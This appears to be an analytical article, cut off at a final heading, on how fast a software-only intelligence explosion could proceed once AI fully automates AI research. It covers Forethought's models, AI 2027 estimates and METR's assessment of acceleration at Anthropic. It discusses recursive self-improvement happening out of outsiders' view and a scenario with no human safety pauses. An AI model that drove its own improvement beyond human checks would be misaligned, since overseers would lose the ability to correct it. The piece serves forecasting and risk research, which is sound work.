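# How long a software-only intelligence explosion would leave after AI research is fully automated

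## What full automation of AI research means, and what is being timed

A software intelligence explosion is a period of accelerating progress in artificial intelligence that AI systems drive themselves, by improving AI software while the stock of computer chips stays the same. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use the term in a report for Forethought, a research organisation. Speed sets this scenario apart from other accounts of rapid AI progress. Chip factories take years to build, and a process that needs no new chips could run its course in months. How many months depends on what kind of AI does the research on the first day, and on how much progress one waits for. No company has reached that first day as of late 2026, although AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, according to Chan, Winter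 and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

### Compute, software and the loop between them

One of the two ways developers get better AI is by using more computing power (compute). They can spend more on chips or wait for chips that provide more compute per dollar. Eth and Davidson give the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that was basically a scaled-up GPT-2. GPT-2 mostly produced nonsense, while GPT-3 could hold a conversation and write working code.

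The other way is to improve the software, which in this literature means everything except raw computing power. It includes the neural network's architecture, the training algorithm, the data, fine-tuning, and "scaffolding", the ordinary programs around a model that let it use tools or work through a long job. It also includes methods that let a model think for longer before it answers.

A software gain can reduce the computing power needed for an existing ability or create a new one. GPT-3.5 Turbo did roughly what GPT-3.5 did with less computing power, whereas GPT-4 did things that GPT-3.5 could not. Developers can often choose between the two kinds of gain. If they find a way to train the same model with half the computing power, they can either use less of it or train a larger, more capable model with the same amount.

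Effective compute puts chips and software on one scale. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, defines it as physical compute multiplied by the quality of the software that uses it. For the largest training run of the day, this gives:

effective compute = software × computing operations per dollar × dollars spent

Because the terms multiply, a tenfold gain in software has the same effect in this framework as a tenfold larger budget. Researchers count such gains in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, so three OOMs are a thousandfold gain.

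Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses this scale to define a "year of AI progress" as one OOM, because effective compute has recently risen about tenfold a year. Forethought assumes that chips and software have each contributed half of that OOM, or slightly more than a threefold rise each. Once chips are held fixed, software has to supply the whole OOM, so one year of AI progress takes two years of software progress at the old pace. Fitting three years of AI progress into one year therefore requires software to improve six times as fast as before.

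To give a sense of the unit, OpenAI took three years to get from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT and three more to get to o3, a model that reasons at length before answering. Forethought also cites an estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that six OOMs, or six years of progress, might correspond to a thousand times more copies of an AI, each of which would think four times faster and be significantly more capable. This is a guess about how inputs convert into ability, which no one has measured for systems beyond human level.

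Today the researchers who improve software are largely people, and their number grows slowly. When AI systems do the work, the number of researchers depends on the software itself. Training a frontier model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that has finished training can use the same chips to run many copies. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that this would already allow hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second, and they expected many millions within a few years. If those copies halve the computing power each one needs, the same chips can run twice as many, and the larger workforce looks for the next improvement.

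Forethought says software "doubles" when it improves by as much as would be useful to research as having twice as many copies working in parallel. It estimates that a doubling of training efficiency counts as about two such doublings, because it also allows a more capable AI model. Forethought admits that this exchange rate is speculative, but some such rate is necessary. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a model which tracks only efficiency describes a "labour explosion", with ever more workers of the same ability, and gives something like a lower bound on what smarter workers could do.

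This kind of feedback is not new, since better chips have long run better chip-design tools. Chan and colleagues (who include Davidson and Eth, so this is not an independent view) think AI differs because the technology itself does a larger share of the work. They add that a company can use an improved AI system for research almost immediately, while a better chip design has to wait for manufacturing and construction.

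Fully automating AI research does not guarantee that progress will accelerate. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, and a larger workforce may only just keep up with the growing difficulty, or fall behind it. A software intelligence explosion occurs if each doubling of software takes less time than the one before. If each takes longer, Eth and Davidson call this a fizzle, though progress can still be very fast at first.

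### ASARA, the starting point

The period being timed starts with the arrival of what Eth and Davidson call ASARA, or "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation", which can substitute for any remote research worker at the companies advancing the state of the art. The definition doesn't specify how many of these systems a company can run or how fast they work.

A company could fully automate its AI research and hardly speed it up. Eth and Davidson raise the possibility that the first systems capable of this will need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of a few thousand people.

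Forethought's August 2025 report therefore stipulates that ASARA replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, which multiplies research labour by 900. Forethought acknowledges that this definition is arbitrary, since a company could also automate its research with systems slightly better than its staff, or with a million far better ones per person. It says that what matters most is using one definition consistently.

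A rough calculation shows how much the timing depends on which system starts the clock. Suppose the first fully automated workforce only matched the output of the people it replaced. To reach 900 times that output on the same chips, software would have to double almost ten times. Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every three months. At that pace, ten doublings would take more than two years, although the pace would presumably pick up on the way. That time counts only if the clock starts with the weaker system rather than with ASARA as stipulated, so two forecasters who agree on the whole course of events could still report very different numbers of months.

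The figures of 30 and 30 come from interviews conducted in March 2024 for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). The interviewers put the same stipulation to five researchers from leading AI companies, except that compute kept growing. One researcher thought it highly unlikely that AI systems would resemble humans in everything but speed, and expected them to be much better at some things and worse at others. This is a fair objection to the words "equally capable". AI research is fully automated only when AI can do even the task it is worst at, and by then the systems may be far better than human researchers at most of the others. The stipulated workforce is therefore best read as a total amount of labour, not as a description of the first systems that could do the job.

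### Where the clock starts and where it stops

The window is the calendar time from the deployment of ASARA until AI has progressed by a further stated amount. Deployment here means that a company starts using ASARA internally for its own research. A public release might come much later or not at all, and Chan and colleagues warn that substantial automation could happen without anyone outside the company seeing it.

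One can define the window as ending after three years' worth of AI progress, after ten years' worth, or when software reaches its effective limits, where nobody can make it any more efficient.

These endpoints can be years apart. In a hypothetical case where AI progress holds steady at four times its recent pace, three years of progress would take nine months and ten years of progress would take two and a half years. If the limits were twelve OOMs above ASARA, software would reach them after three years. In Forethought's simulation, the last stretch takes longer than such a steady rate suggests, because improvements become harder to find as software nears its limits. In a fizzle, software might make three years' worth of progress fairly soon but not reach its limits for decades.

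Forethought's headline figures give the chance that a certain amount of progress happens within some one-year or four-month period, which need not start when ASARA is deployed. When progress is accelerating, the fastest year may begin well after deployment. A simulation run can therefore include a year with three years' worth of progress even if the first year after ASARA has less.

### From Good's machine to Forethought's model

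The statistician I. J. Good set out the basic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good also expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines. His argument doesn't include a rate of improvement, so it can't distinguish an explosion that takes a week from one that takes a century.

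Later writers tried to supply the rate. Ord traces a little-known line of computer scientists, including Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Hans Moravec from 1999, who modelled the loop with differential equations in which the speed of improvement depends on the level already reached. More recent work draws on growth economics, especially a 1995 model by Charles Jones in which new ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. Once AI supplies the research labour, that labour equals the available compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software, and growth in efficiency can drive further growth even under Jones's rather pessimistic assumptions.

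Davidson's 2023 framework applied this kind of economics to AI development as a whole. He simulated software research, hardware research and spending together, with AI taking over more and more of the tasks. He timed the interval from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. His median was about three years. He guessed that the next step, from AI at the level of a human professional to AI far above it, would take less than a year, but this was not his main subject.

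The 2025 reports start roughly where that interval ends. In March, Eth and Davidson held hardware constant and asked whether software alone could sustain accelerating progress. They used historical data on how much research effort each improvement had required, and concluded, without much confidence either way, that an explosion was at least decently likely.

The August report also estimated how fast and how far the explosion would go. It added estimates of the jump in speed when ASARA arrives and of the room left for improvement, and ran many simulations with different values for each. It gave a probability of about 60% that the explosion will compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and described the whole model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

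### The conditions of the scenario

All of Forethought's estimates in months assume a particular scenario. An AI developer deploys ASARA internally and fully automates its research. From then on, humans never delay the work, whether to understand the new systems, check that they are safe or assess the legal risk. The compute available for research stays constant, and each doubling of effective compute continues to improve AI as much as it has in recent years.

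Assuming constant compute makes the estimated window longer. Both reports say that hardware will probably keep growing after ASARA, which would add to the progress from software. Assuming no pauses makes the estimate shorter, and this is a strong assumption for a period when a company's staff may not understand its newest systems. Eth and Davidson say their analysis describes what happens by default, if companies pursue what they see as their short-term interest, and they hope that people will choose otherwise.

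The condition about scaling could be wrong in either direction. Developers may have to spend much of their fixed compute generating good training data, which they did not need to do in the past, or they may find designs that gain more from each doubling than today's models do.

Treating the arrival of ASARA as a clean start is a simplification, because less capable AI systems will already have sped up research and made some of the easier improvements, leaving fewer for ASARA to find.

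Under these conditions, the length of the window depends mainly on three quantities. The initial speed-up is how many times faster software progresses when ASARA is first deployed than it did from 2020 to 2024. Doubling it halves every later interval. The returns to software research are how much further software improves each time the total research effort put into it doubles, and they determine whether progress then accelerates or slows. The distance to effective limits is the number of OOMs by which software can still improve. Because Forethought assumes that returns shrink steadily as software approaches those limits, this distance also determines how long any acceleration can last.

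## How much faster research becomes when AI takes it over

Forethought estimates that research would initially speed up by a factor of between 2 and 32, with a median of 8. It draws the value from a log-uniform distribution, so a value between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 16 and 32. Software has recently doubled every three months. With the speed-up, the first doubling would take about six and a half weeks at the bottom of the range, eleven days at the median and three days at the top. If the starting speed then stayed constant, three years' worth of AI progress would take three years at the bottom, nine months at the median and a little over two months at the top.

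Even a 32-fold speed-up is far below the 900-fold increase in research labour from ASARA, because the new researchers would have to share the existing chips for their experiments, and many of them would pursue the same ideas or wait for one another's results. An estimate of the initial speed-up therefore depends on how much these constraints reduce the gain from the extra labour.

### What AI researchers expect

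The five researchers interviewed for Forethought in March 2024 answered the question in two ways. Asked outright how much faster AI progress would become, they gave figures from 2 to 20, with a geometric mean of 5. Since software supplies only half of recent progress, Forethought converts this into a tenfold speed-up of software. The interviewers also asked about each source of gain separately, such as having fewer bugs or running experiments at a smaller scale. The same people's answers then came to 14, or 28 for software. (If compute goes on contributing what it did before, the exact conversions are 9 and 27, but the difference hardly matters at speeds this high.)

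The gap between 5 and 14 matters more, because the same people gave both figures for the same scenario. When people add up gains piece by piece, they may count some twice. For instance, making an experiment smaller also reduces the compute a bug in it can waste. People who estimate the total directly may forget a source of gain, or may sensibly allow for obstacles nobody listed. Five interviews can't settle which answer is better, and these took place before the first reasoning models came out.

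Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues published the scenario forecast AI 2027 in 2025. If a company has far more researchers but no more chips, each researcher gets less compute, so they asked AI researchers how they would cope with a tenth of their current compute. The researchers said they would make progress only 40% more slowly. If every further tenfold cut slowed progress by the same 40%, then 900 times the labour on the same chips would still produce about 200 times the progress. The AI 2027 team added a few other assumptions and arrived at a speed-up of 21, so those assumptions must account for much of the difference. The extrapolation is also long, because ASARA would have about a 900th of today's compute for each hour of human-equivalent thinking, and nobody has tried to do research under those conditions.

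The same team also estimated specific gains from abundant AI labour: smaller experiments, better choices about which ones to run, better designs and less wasted compute. Allowing for compute shortages, it estimated that research would go 5 times faster with a "superhuman coder" and 417 times faster with a "superhuman AI researcher". The coder would match the best human programmers but lag behind in research taste, the sense of which experiments are worth running. The AI researcher would be as fast and numerous as ASARA, but each copy would match the best human researcher rather than the person it replaced.

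Forethought places ASARA closer to the coder, though not quite consistently, since it calls the coder "maybe similarly capable" in one place and less capable in another. The two figures differ by a factor of more than 80, so they are little help in estimating a number for anything in between. They do suggest that the quality of the researchers matters enormously, and ASARA's definition leaves quality out.

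Ryan Greenblatt and Lifland consider the effect of losing research labour instead of gaining it. In their example, a company with 900 researchers suddenly has only 30, each thinking at a thirtieth of the normal speed, while its chips stay the same. Together, the 30 would do the work of one person. Anyone who expects progress at such a company to nearly stop believes that labour matters a great deal, and should perhaps expect a great deal from 900 times more of it. Forethought takes this as a reason to expect a big multiplier but does not attach a number to it.

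The inference is not conclusive, because a company with too few people for its chips, or too few chips for its people, leaves the excess idle. Cutting labour could therefore slow research much more than adding the same proportion would speed it up. The thought experiment is a good reason to doubt that only compute matters, but it doesn't show where between 2 and 32 the answer lies.

### A formula for labour and chips

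Forethought also calculates the speed-up from the economic formula that it uses in its simulation:

pace of software progress = (thinking speed × copies^λ)^α × compute^(1−α) ÷ software^β

Here α is the weight of labour relative to the compute for experiments, and Forethought's median assumption is 0.5. The exponent λ accounts for researchers getting in one another's way. If it were 1, thirty researchers would do thirty times the work of one, but Forethought sets it at 0.6. Dividing by software^β accounts for progress slowing as the easy improvements run out. Deploying ASARA doesn't immediately change a company's compute or software, so at first only the labour term changes.

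Having 30 times as many researchers raises the pace of research by a factor of 30^(0.6 × 0.5), or about 2.8. Having each of them think 30 times as fast raises it by a factor of 30^0.5, or about 5.5. Together, these changes make research about 15 times as fast. Faster thinking raises the pace more than extra researchers do because it doesn't add duplicated work or coordination.

The result depends heavily on α. With λ still at 0.6, an α of 0.3 gives a speed-up of about 5, and an α of 0.7 gives about 45. Forethought's full range of speed-ups, 2 to 32, corresponds to an α between roughly 0.13 and 0.64. The result is therefore only as reliable as the opinion about compute's importance that determines α. The formula also assumes that extra labour can always partly make up for scarce experiments, which some critics deny.

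Forethought sets its median at 8, below all of its figures (10, 15, 21 and 28) except the 5 for a superhuman coder. It expects ASARA to add less than these methods suggest because less capable AI systems will already have made some of the easier improvements. It describes the choice as erring on the conservative side and does not calculate how large the deduction should be.

Another reason for some caution is that the agreement among the estimates is less impressive than it seems. The figures of 21 and 5 come from the same team, the 10 and the 28 come from the same five people, and the 15 follows from exponents that Forethought chose. None of them is based on a measurement of AI speeding up a company's research, and there was very little to measure when Forethought published them in August 2025.

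### What METR found at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff. METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

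The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts scores from many benchmarks on one scale. According to extracts in the newsletter thezvi, Anthropic's models have risen on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic gave earlier because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models, whose training runs finished between July and October. People outside the company who look only at released models will therefore see less acceleration, and they can't test the unreleased models that account for the difference.

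METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it is very uncertain about this number. As Rodriguez summarises METR's reasoning in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a wave of hiring, a new store of data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but doesn't explain why it has lasted. METR also thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

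Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. METR submitted a report of about a hundred pages, and Anthropic, which had the right to redact it, removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carried in full, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. That may well be true, but readers must still rely on METR's judgement, particularly for the 80% figure. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR does not accept payment for its work, although AI companies do give it access to their models.

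The 1.9 figure covers well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and progress on messier work may have been slower. METR also warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to the normal rate would look like an acceleration.

Humans were still in charge of the research that METR examined. Staff said that AI speeds up the work mainly by assisting them, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. McCandlish summarised METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that AI cannot yet build its own successor but may be able to in the near future. METR's figure therefore measures the period before ASARA. METR saw no significant bottleneck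 that would stop further progress within twelve months, but it is not confident of this and changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

### What the companies report about themselves

The companies' own measures of automation are more dramatic than METR's, but it is harder to estimate from them how much faster research becomes. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research that Claude "leads", which rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People supervised the work Claude led, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude was leading.

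Claude's share of the work also doesn't directly measure how much faster research goes. If the 26% is a share of researchers' time, Claude does its part instantly, and everything else takes as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Any further speedup would have to come from Claude helping with work that people lead, which fits what staff told METR.

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that each engineer was producing eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, though it said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what the figure would mean for research as a whole. If each line of code is as good and as concise as before, every standard economic model he tried implies that coding agents have at least doubled a researcher's total output. Some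 of his colleagues disagree. AI-written code may well be wordier than what people wrote by hand, so the condition may not hold.

AI's performance on a single task can improve far more than the pace of research does. In one of its recurring tests, Anthropic has each new model make some training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that the speed models achieved rose from about three times the original in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, and notes that no one has audited Anthropic's figures. METR estimates that the company's overall pace of research only doubled over roughly the same period.

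The highest estimates come from Anthropic's staff. In informal Slack polls, employees who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had objected to another Anthropic survey because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

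Such claims can also be unclear. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets an earlier claim of a fourfold gain strictly. Under this interpretation, Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI tools or to give them up and have every technical employee work four hours, without tiring, for each hour they work now. The post calls a gain of that size very unlikely.

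Both Anthropic and OpenAI have also announced a threshold for AI that improves AI. Anthropic's is the point at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress, and in August 2026 the company said its models had not reached it. METR partly disagreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), finding it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already done so.

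On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Anthropic based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The day before, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The statements are compatible because the announcement was about the direction of the company's research, not a single model. The announcement is partly a forecast, so it shouldn't count as a separate measurement that confirms METR's.

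OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for AI self-improvement, while its companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, fell short of that level. The newsletter thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement that Astra is the first model at this level that it is deploying externally, which leaves open whether an internal model reached it earlier. Because the rating is a category, it can't be used to calculate how much a model speeds up research.

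### Putting the measured speed into the model

METR's figure of 1.9 covers progress from compute and software together, so it has to be converted to a figure for software alone before it can be used in Forethought's model. If, as Forethought assumes, each used to supply half of the progress, and compute has kept growing at its old rate, then the overall speed is the average of 1 for compute and the speed for software. For that average to be 1.9, software must be progressing 2.8 times as fast as before. The same conversion changes the ends of METR's confidence interval to 2 and 4.6.

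The baselines also differ. METR compares the past year with March 2024 to October 2025, while Forethought compares ASARA with 2020 to 2024. Epoch AI, a research institute that maintains the original capabilities index, found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models. If METR's baseline period was already faster than the years before it, software at Anthropic now improves at more than 2.8 times its 2020–24 pace. METR also warns of an unusually slow stretch from 2023 to 2025, which would lower that multiple.

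The units also differ, since a benchmark index need not rise at the same rate as software efficiency. METR saw internal data on algorithmic efficiency, which would be closer to what Forethought models, but the public case relies mainly on the index.

If the figure of 2.8 is right, it casts doubt on the bottom of Forethought's range. In about an eighth of Forethought's draws, which lie between 2 and 2.8, a company that replaced its entire staff with ASARA would improve its software no faster than Anthropic did in October 2026, when people still led most of the work. This could happen if the easy improvements had run out by then, but it would be surprising with 900 times the labour. The conflict disappears at the low end of METR's interval, where software would be improving only twice as fast as before.

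The observed speed also allows a rough check on the formula. With α at 0.5, the speed of software progress is proportional to the square root of researchers' productivity. If AI is responsible for 80% of the acceleration, AI alone has made software progress about 2.4 times as fast. Under the formula, researchers would have to be about six times as productive to achieve that, which is three times Kwa's minimum and half of what the staff report.

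If the true productivity gain is only fourfold, a figure Redwood Research already found hard to believe for an earlier model, then either labour must have more weight than Forethought assumes, with α at about 0.64, or the benchmark index exaggerates how much software has improved. Under the first explanation, ASARA would speed up software progress by a factor of more than 30, which is at the top of Forethought's range. The second gives no reason to move the estimate from the middle of that range. These inputs are too uncertain to show which explanation is right.

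### What partial automation leaves for ASARA

Forethought's factor of 8 is relative to the pace of software progress from 2020 to 2024, not the pace just before ASARA arrives. If software is already improving 2.8 times as fast by then, ASARA would need to multiply the pace by slightly less than three to reach 8. A smaller jump does not in itself lengthen the window, because the window's length depends on the speed after deployment. But it does make the start of the window harder to notice, particularly for outsiders, who see only released models.

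Using up the easy software improvements before ASARA arrives lengthens the window. Suppose reaching ASARA takes a fixed amount of effective compute. If software progresses faster, a company gets there sooner, when it owns fewer chips. Software must then have supplied more of the total, so researchers have already made more of the available improvements. ASARA therefore starts with harder problems and less compute for its experiments.

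As a rough guide, Forethought's median values imply a β of 0.25, which means that each doubling of software slows a given workforce by about 16%. At the old pace, growth in staff and compute made up for this slowdown, but nothing offsets it for doublings beyond those the old pace would have produced. It takes nearly four of these extra doublings to bring the formula's figure down from 15 to 8.

If software at Anthropic has really improved 2.8 times as fast since October 2025, the company made about seven extra doublings in a year. That would reduce the 15 to between 4 and 5, and it would reduce the 28 from the interviews to 8. Forethought's median then looks less conservative than it did in 2025, at least for anyone who starts from the formula. A few more years of partial automation would lower these figures further. (Forethought also simulated a gradual rise from today's AI to ASARA and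 found that its broad conclusions held.)

This calculation assumes a fixed supply of easy improvements, which is probably too pessimistic. Reasoning models created a line of research that hardly existed in 2023, and much of the early work was comparatively easy. If AI systems open up more such areas on the way to ASARA, the deduction for easy gains should be smaller. The estimate of seven extra doublings is also only as reliable as the benchmark index behind it, and that index consists of gradable tasks, where one would expect partial automation to show up first.

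## The threshold between accelerating and slowing progress

The initial speed-up determines how long the first doubling of software takes after ASARA arrives. The second doubling takes less time than the first if the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding further improvements, and more time if it grows more slowly.

### AI researchers who write papers

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in which all research consists of writing papers. Each researcher is an AGI (artificial general intelligence, here meaning an AI that can do every task in software research) that writes one paper a month and never gets better at it. The papers only reduce the computing power each AGI needs, so when efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AGIs.

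Suppose research starts with one AGI, which takes two months to write the two papers needed for the first doubling of efficiency. In the fizzle, each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last. Two AGIs then take three months to write the next six papers, and four AGIs take four and a half months to write the 18 after that. In the explosion, each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, so it takes 75% as long as the last one did.

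| Doubling | AGIs at work | Papers (fizzle) | Months (fizzle) | Papers (explosion) | Months (explosion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 8 | 54 | 6.75 | 6.75 | 0.84 |

Research gets harder in both cases. The explosion happens because the number of AGIs doubles each time software doubles, while the number of papers needed for the next doubling grows more slowly. If the number of papers also doubled each time, to 2, 4 and 8, every software doubling would take two months and software would improve exponentially.

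The two rates would match exactly only by coincidence. But Eth and Davidson suggest that people might keep progress close to this path by putting up barriers when it seems too fast and removing them when it seems too slow, much as governments did with lockdowns during the COVID pandemic. Forethought's scenario excludes such deliberate slowing.

The same condition can be stated using the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of all the research ever done. Suppose the field in the fizzle already had one paper when the AGIs started. The total then triples with each doubling of software, from 1 to 3, 9 and 27. Tripling is about 1.6 doublings, so software doubles about 0.63 times for each doubling of the total, which is the value of r. In the explosion, with four papers at the start, the total rises by half each time (4, 6, 9, 13.5), so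 r is about 1.7. In the exponential case, r is exactly 1.

### The law of motion

Forethought replaces the papers with a version of Jones's growth model. Apart from some constants that set the units, it consists of three equations:

rate of improvement = research input^λ × software^(1−β)

research input = labour^α × compute^(1−α)

labour = software × a constant

The exponents are the same as in the formula for the initial speed-up. λ reflects crowding among researchers, α is the weight of labour relative to compute, and β reflects ideas getting harder to find. If research input doubles overnight, the pace of progress rises by a factor of 2^λ, or about 1.5 if λ is 0.6. If β were zero, a fixed research input would improve software by the same percentage every month. The higher β is, the faster that percentage falls as software improves. The last equation makes labour depend on software, which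 completes the feedback loop between them.

(The earlier formula applied λ only to the number of copies, whereas here it applies to labour and compute together. The difference doesn't matter for what follows, because compute stays fixed.)

To see whether progress accelerates, one can divide the rate of improvement by the level of software, which gives the growth rate in percentage terms. Since compute is constant and labour is proportional to software, only software is left on the right-hand side:

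growth rate = software^(λα − β) × a constant

Doubling software raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^(λα) through the extra labour and lowers it by a factor of 2^β through the extra difficulty. The next doubling therefore takes 2^(β − λα) times as long as the last. Forethought writes p for λα and r for p/β, so β equals p/r and the rule becomes:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

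When r is 1, the exponent is zero and every doubling takes the same amount of time. If r is above 1, the exponent is negative and each doubling is shorter than the last. If r is below 1, each doubling is longer.

The ratio p/β equals the number of software doublings per doubling of research effort. To see why, suppose a field of human researchers grows at a constant rate while its software also improves at a constant rate. Each doubling of labour raises the pace of improvement by p doublings, and each doubling of software lowers it by β doublings. For the pace to stay constant, software must double p/β times whenever labour doubles. Researchers can therefore try to estimate r from human work, before ASARA exists. Once AI does the research, every doubling of software also doubles the labour, which is enough to support r more doublings at the current pace. If r is above 1, the loop produces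 more labour than it needs to maintain that pace.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* also puts the threshold at 1, but it defines r as λ/β, without α. That model assumes only labour drives progress. Epoch AI warns that it will overstate the case for an explosion if experiments are important too and better software doesn't much reduce the compute they need. Forethought's α is one way to allow for this. With α at 0.5, Epoch AI's ratio would have to exceed 2 before progress accelerated on fixed chips, so a published value of r is hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

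The threshold also depends on the units. It is 1 only because Forethought measures software by the labour it provides. Forethought counts each doubling of training efficiency as about two doublings of software, so if progress were measured in training efficiency instead, both the value and the threshold would be about half as large, which would put the threshold at about 0.5.

### How quickly the pace changes

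The value of r determines whether doublings get shorter or longer, but both r and p affect by how much. Forethought's median for p is 0.3, with a range from 0.15 to 0.6. At the median, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace of research by 23%. The table gives the length of each doubling as a percentage of the one before. In the last column, p is 1, so twice the labour does research twice as fast, as in the toy model.

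| | p = 0.15 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.7 | 105% | 109% | 120% | 135% |
| r = 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| r = 1.2 | 98% | 97% | 93% | 89% |
| r = 3 | 93% | 87% | 76% | 63% |

An r of 1.2 with a p of 0.6 gives the same acceleration as an r of 3 with a p of 0.15. At Forethought's median values, an r of 1.2 and a p of 0.3, software would have to double 20 times, a millionfold improvement, before the pace of progress doubled once. Progress would therefore look much like steady exponential growth for a long time. With the same p and an r of 2.5, roughly Forethought's median for cases where progress accelerates, the pace doubles after five or six doublings of software.

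A low p also limits acceleration no matter how large r is. If p were 0.3, each doubling would take 81% as long as the one before even if ideas never got harder to find, because research would speed up only through extra labour, which has strongly diminishing returns.

Forethought draws r and p independently in its simulations, although both depend on λ and α. A run with a high p and a middling r therefore implies a high β, meaning that ideas quickly become harder to find. Forethought draws them independently because it considers the best available evidence to be about r itself. Someone who trusts that evidence and then learns that extra labour is more useful than expected should conclude that the difficulty of finding ideas also rises faster than expected.

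Software progress can be very fast at first even if it is slowing. Eth and Davidson give an example in which the first doubling after ASARA takes a month and r is 0.7. They leave out crowding, so p is in effect 1, and each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software improves about 30-fold in the first ten months, but only about fourfold in the second year.

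Eth and Davidson consider the first year roughly comparable to recent annual progress from software and hardware together, which they put very roughly at 64-fold. The August report instead treats a year of AI progress as eight doublings of software, so the five doublings in this example would equal only about seven and a half months of progress. Either way, the progress would come when AI could already do all the research at an AI company, which is why Eth and Davidson don't find a fizzle particularly reassuring.

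With p at Forethought's median of 0.3, each doubling in the example would take only 9% longer than the last, and software would improve more than 300-fold in the first year. Weak returns to extra labour make a fizzle more gradual, because the growing workforce contributes less to the pace of progress and, with r fixed, β must be lower too. They also make an explosion more gradual. In Eth and Davidson's other example, r is 3 and the doublings take 30, 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If this continued, software would become infinitely good after 82 days. With p at 0.3, that would take nearly eight months.

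### Infinity and the ceiling

Whenever r stays above 1, the formula predicts infinitely good software, a result no one expects. In the toy explosion, the doubling times of 2, 1.5, 1.125 months and so on add up to 2 ÷ (1 − 0.75), or eight months, so an infinite number of doublings would have to fit into that time. After the twentieth doubling, an AGI would need a millionth of its original computing power, and the next doubling would take less than five hours.

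This happens because, in the equations, improvements get harder to find but enough research will always double the software again. Forethought therefore adds a ceiling at the effective limits of software and lowers r by the same amount with every doubling, so that r reaches zero at the ceiling, where further research achieves nothing.

The ceiling also makes r fall from its starting value, so r can start above 1 without staying there. Progress accelerates until r drops to 1, then slows down. The slowdown begins after a sixth of the doublings between ASARA and the ceiling if r starts at 1.2, and after two thirds of them if r starts at 3. Every explosion in the simulation therefore slows down before software reaches the ceiling, and the distance to the ceiling affects the speed of progress long before then.

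Forethought has no direct evidence that r falls in this steady way and says the assumption could easily be very wrong in either direction. Returns might fall sharply while software is still far from its limits, for example if further gains required enormous experiments. Or they might stay near their starting value until software is within a factor of ten of the limits, and progress would then accelerate for much longer.

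### Do Ord's conditions agree?

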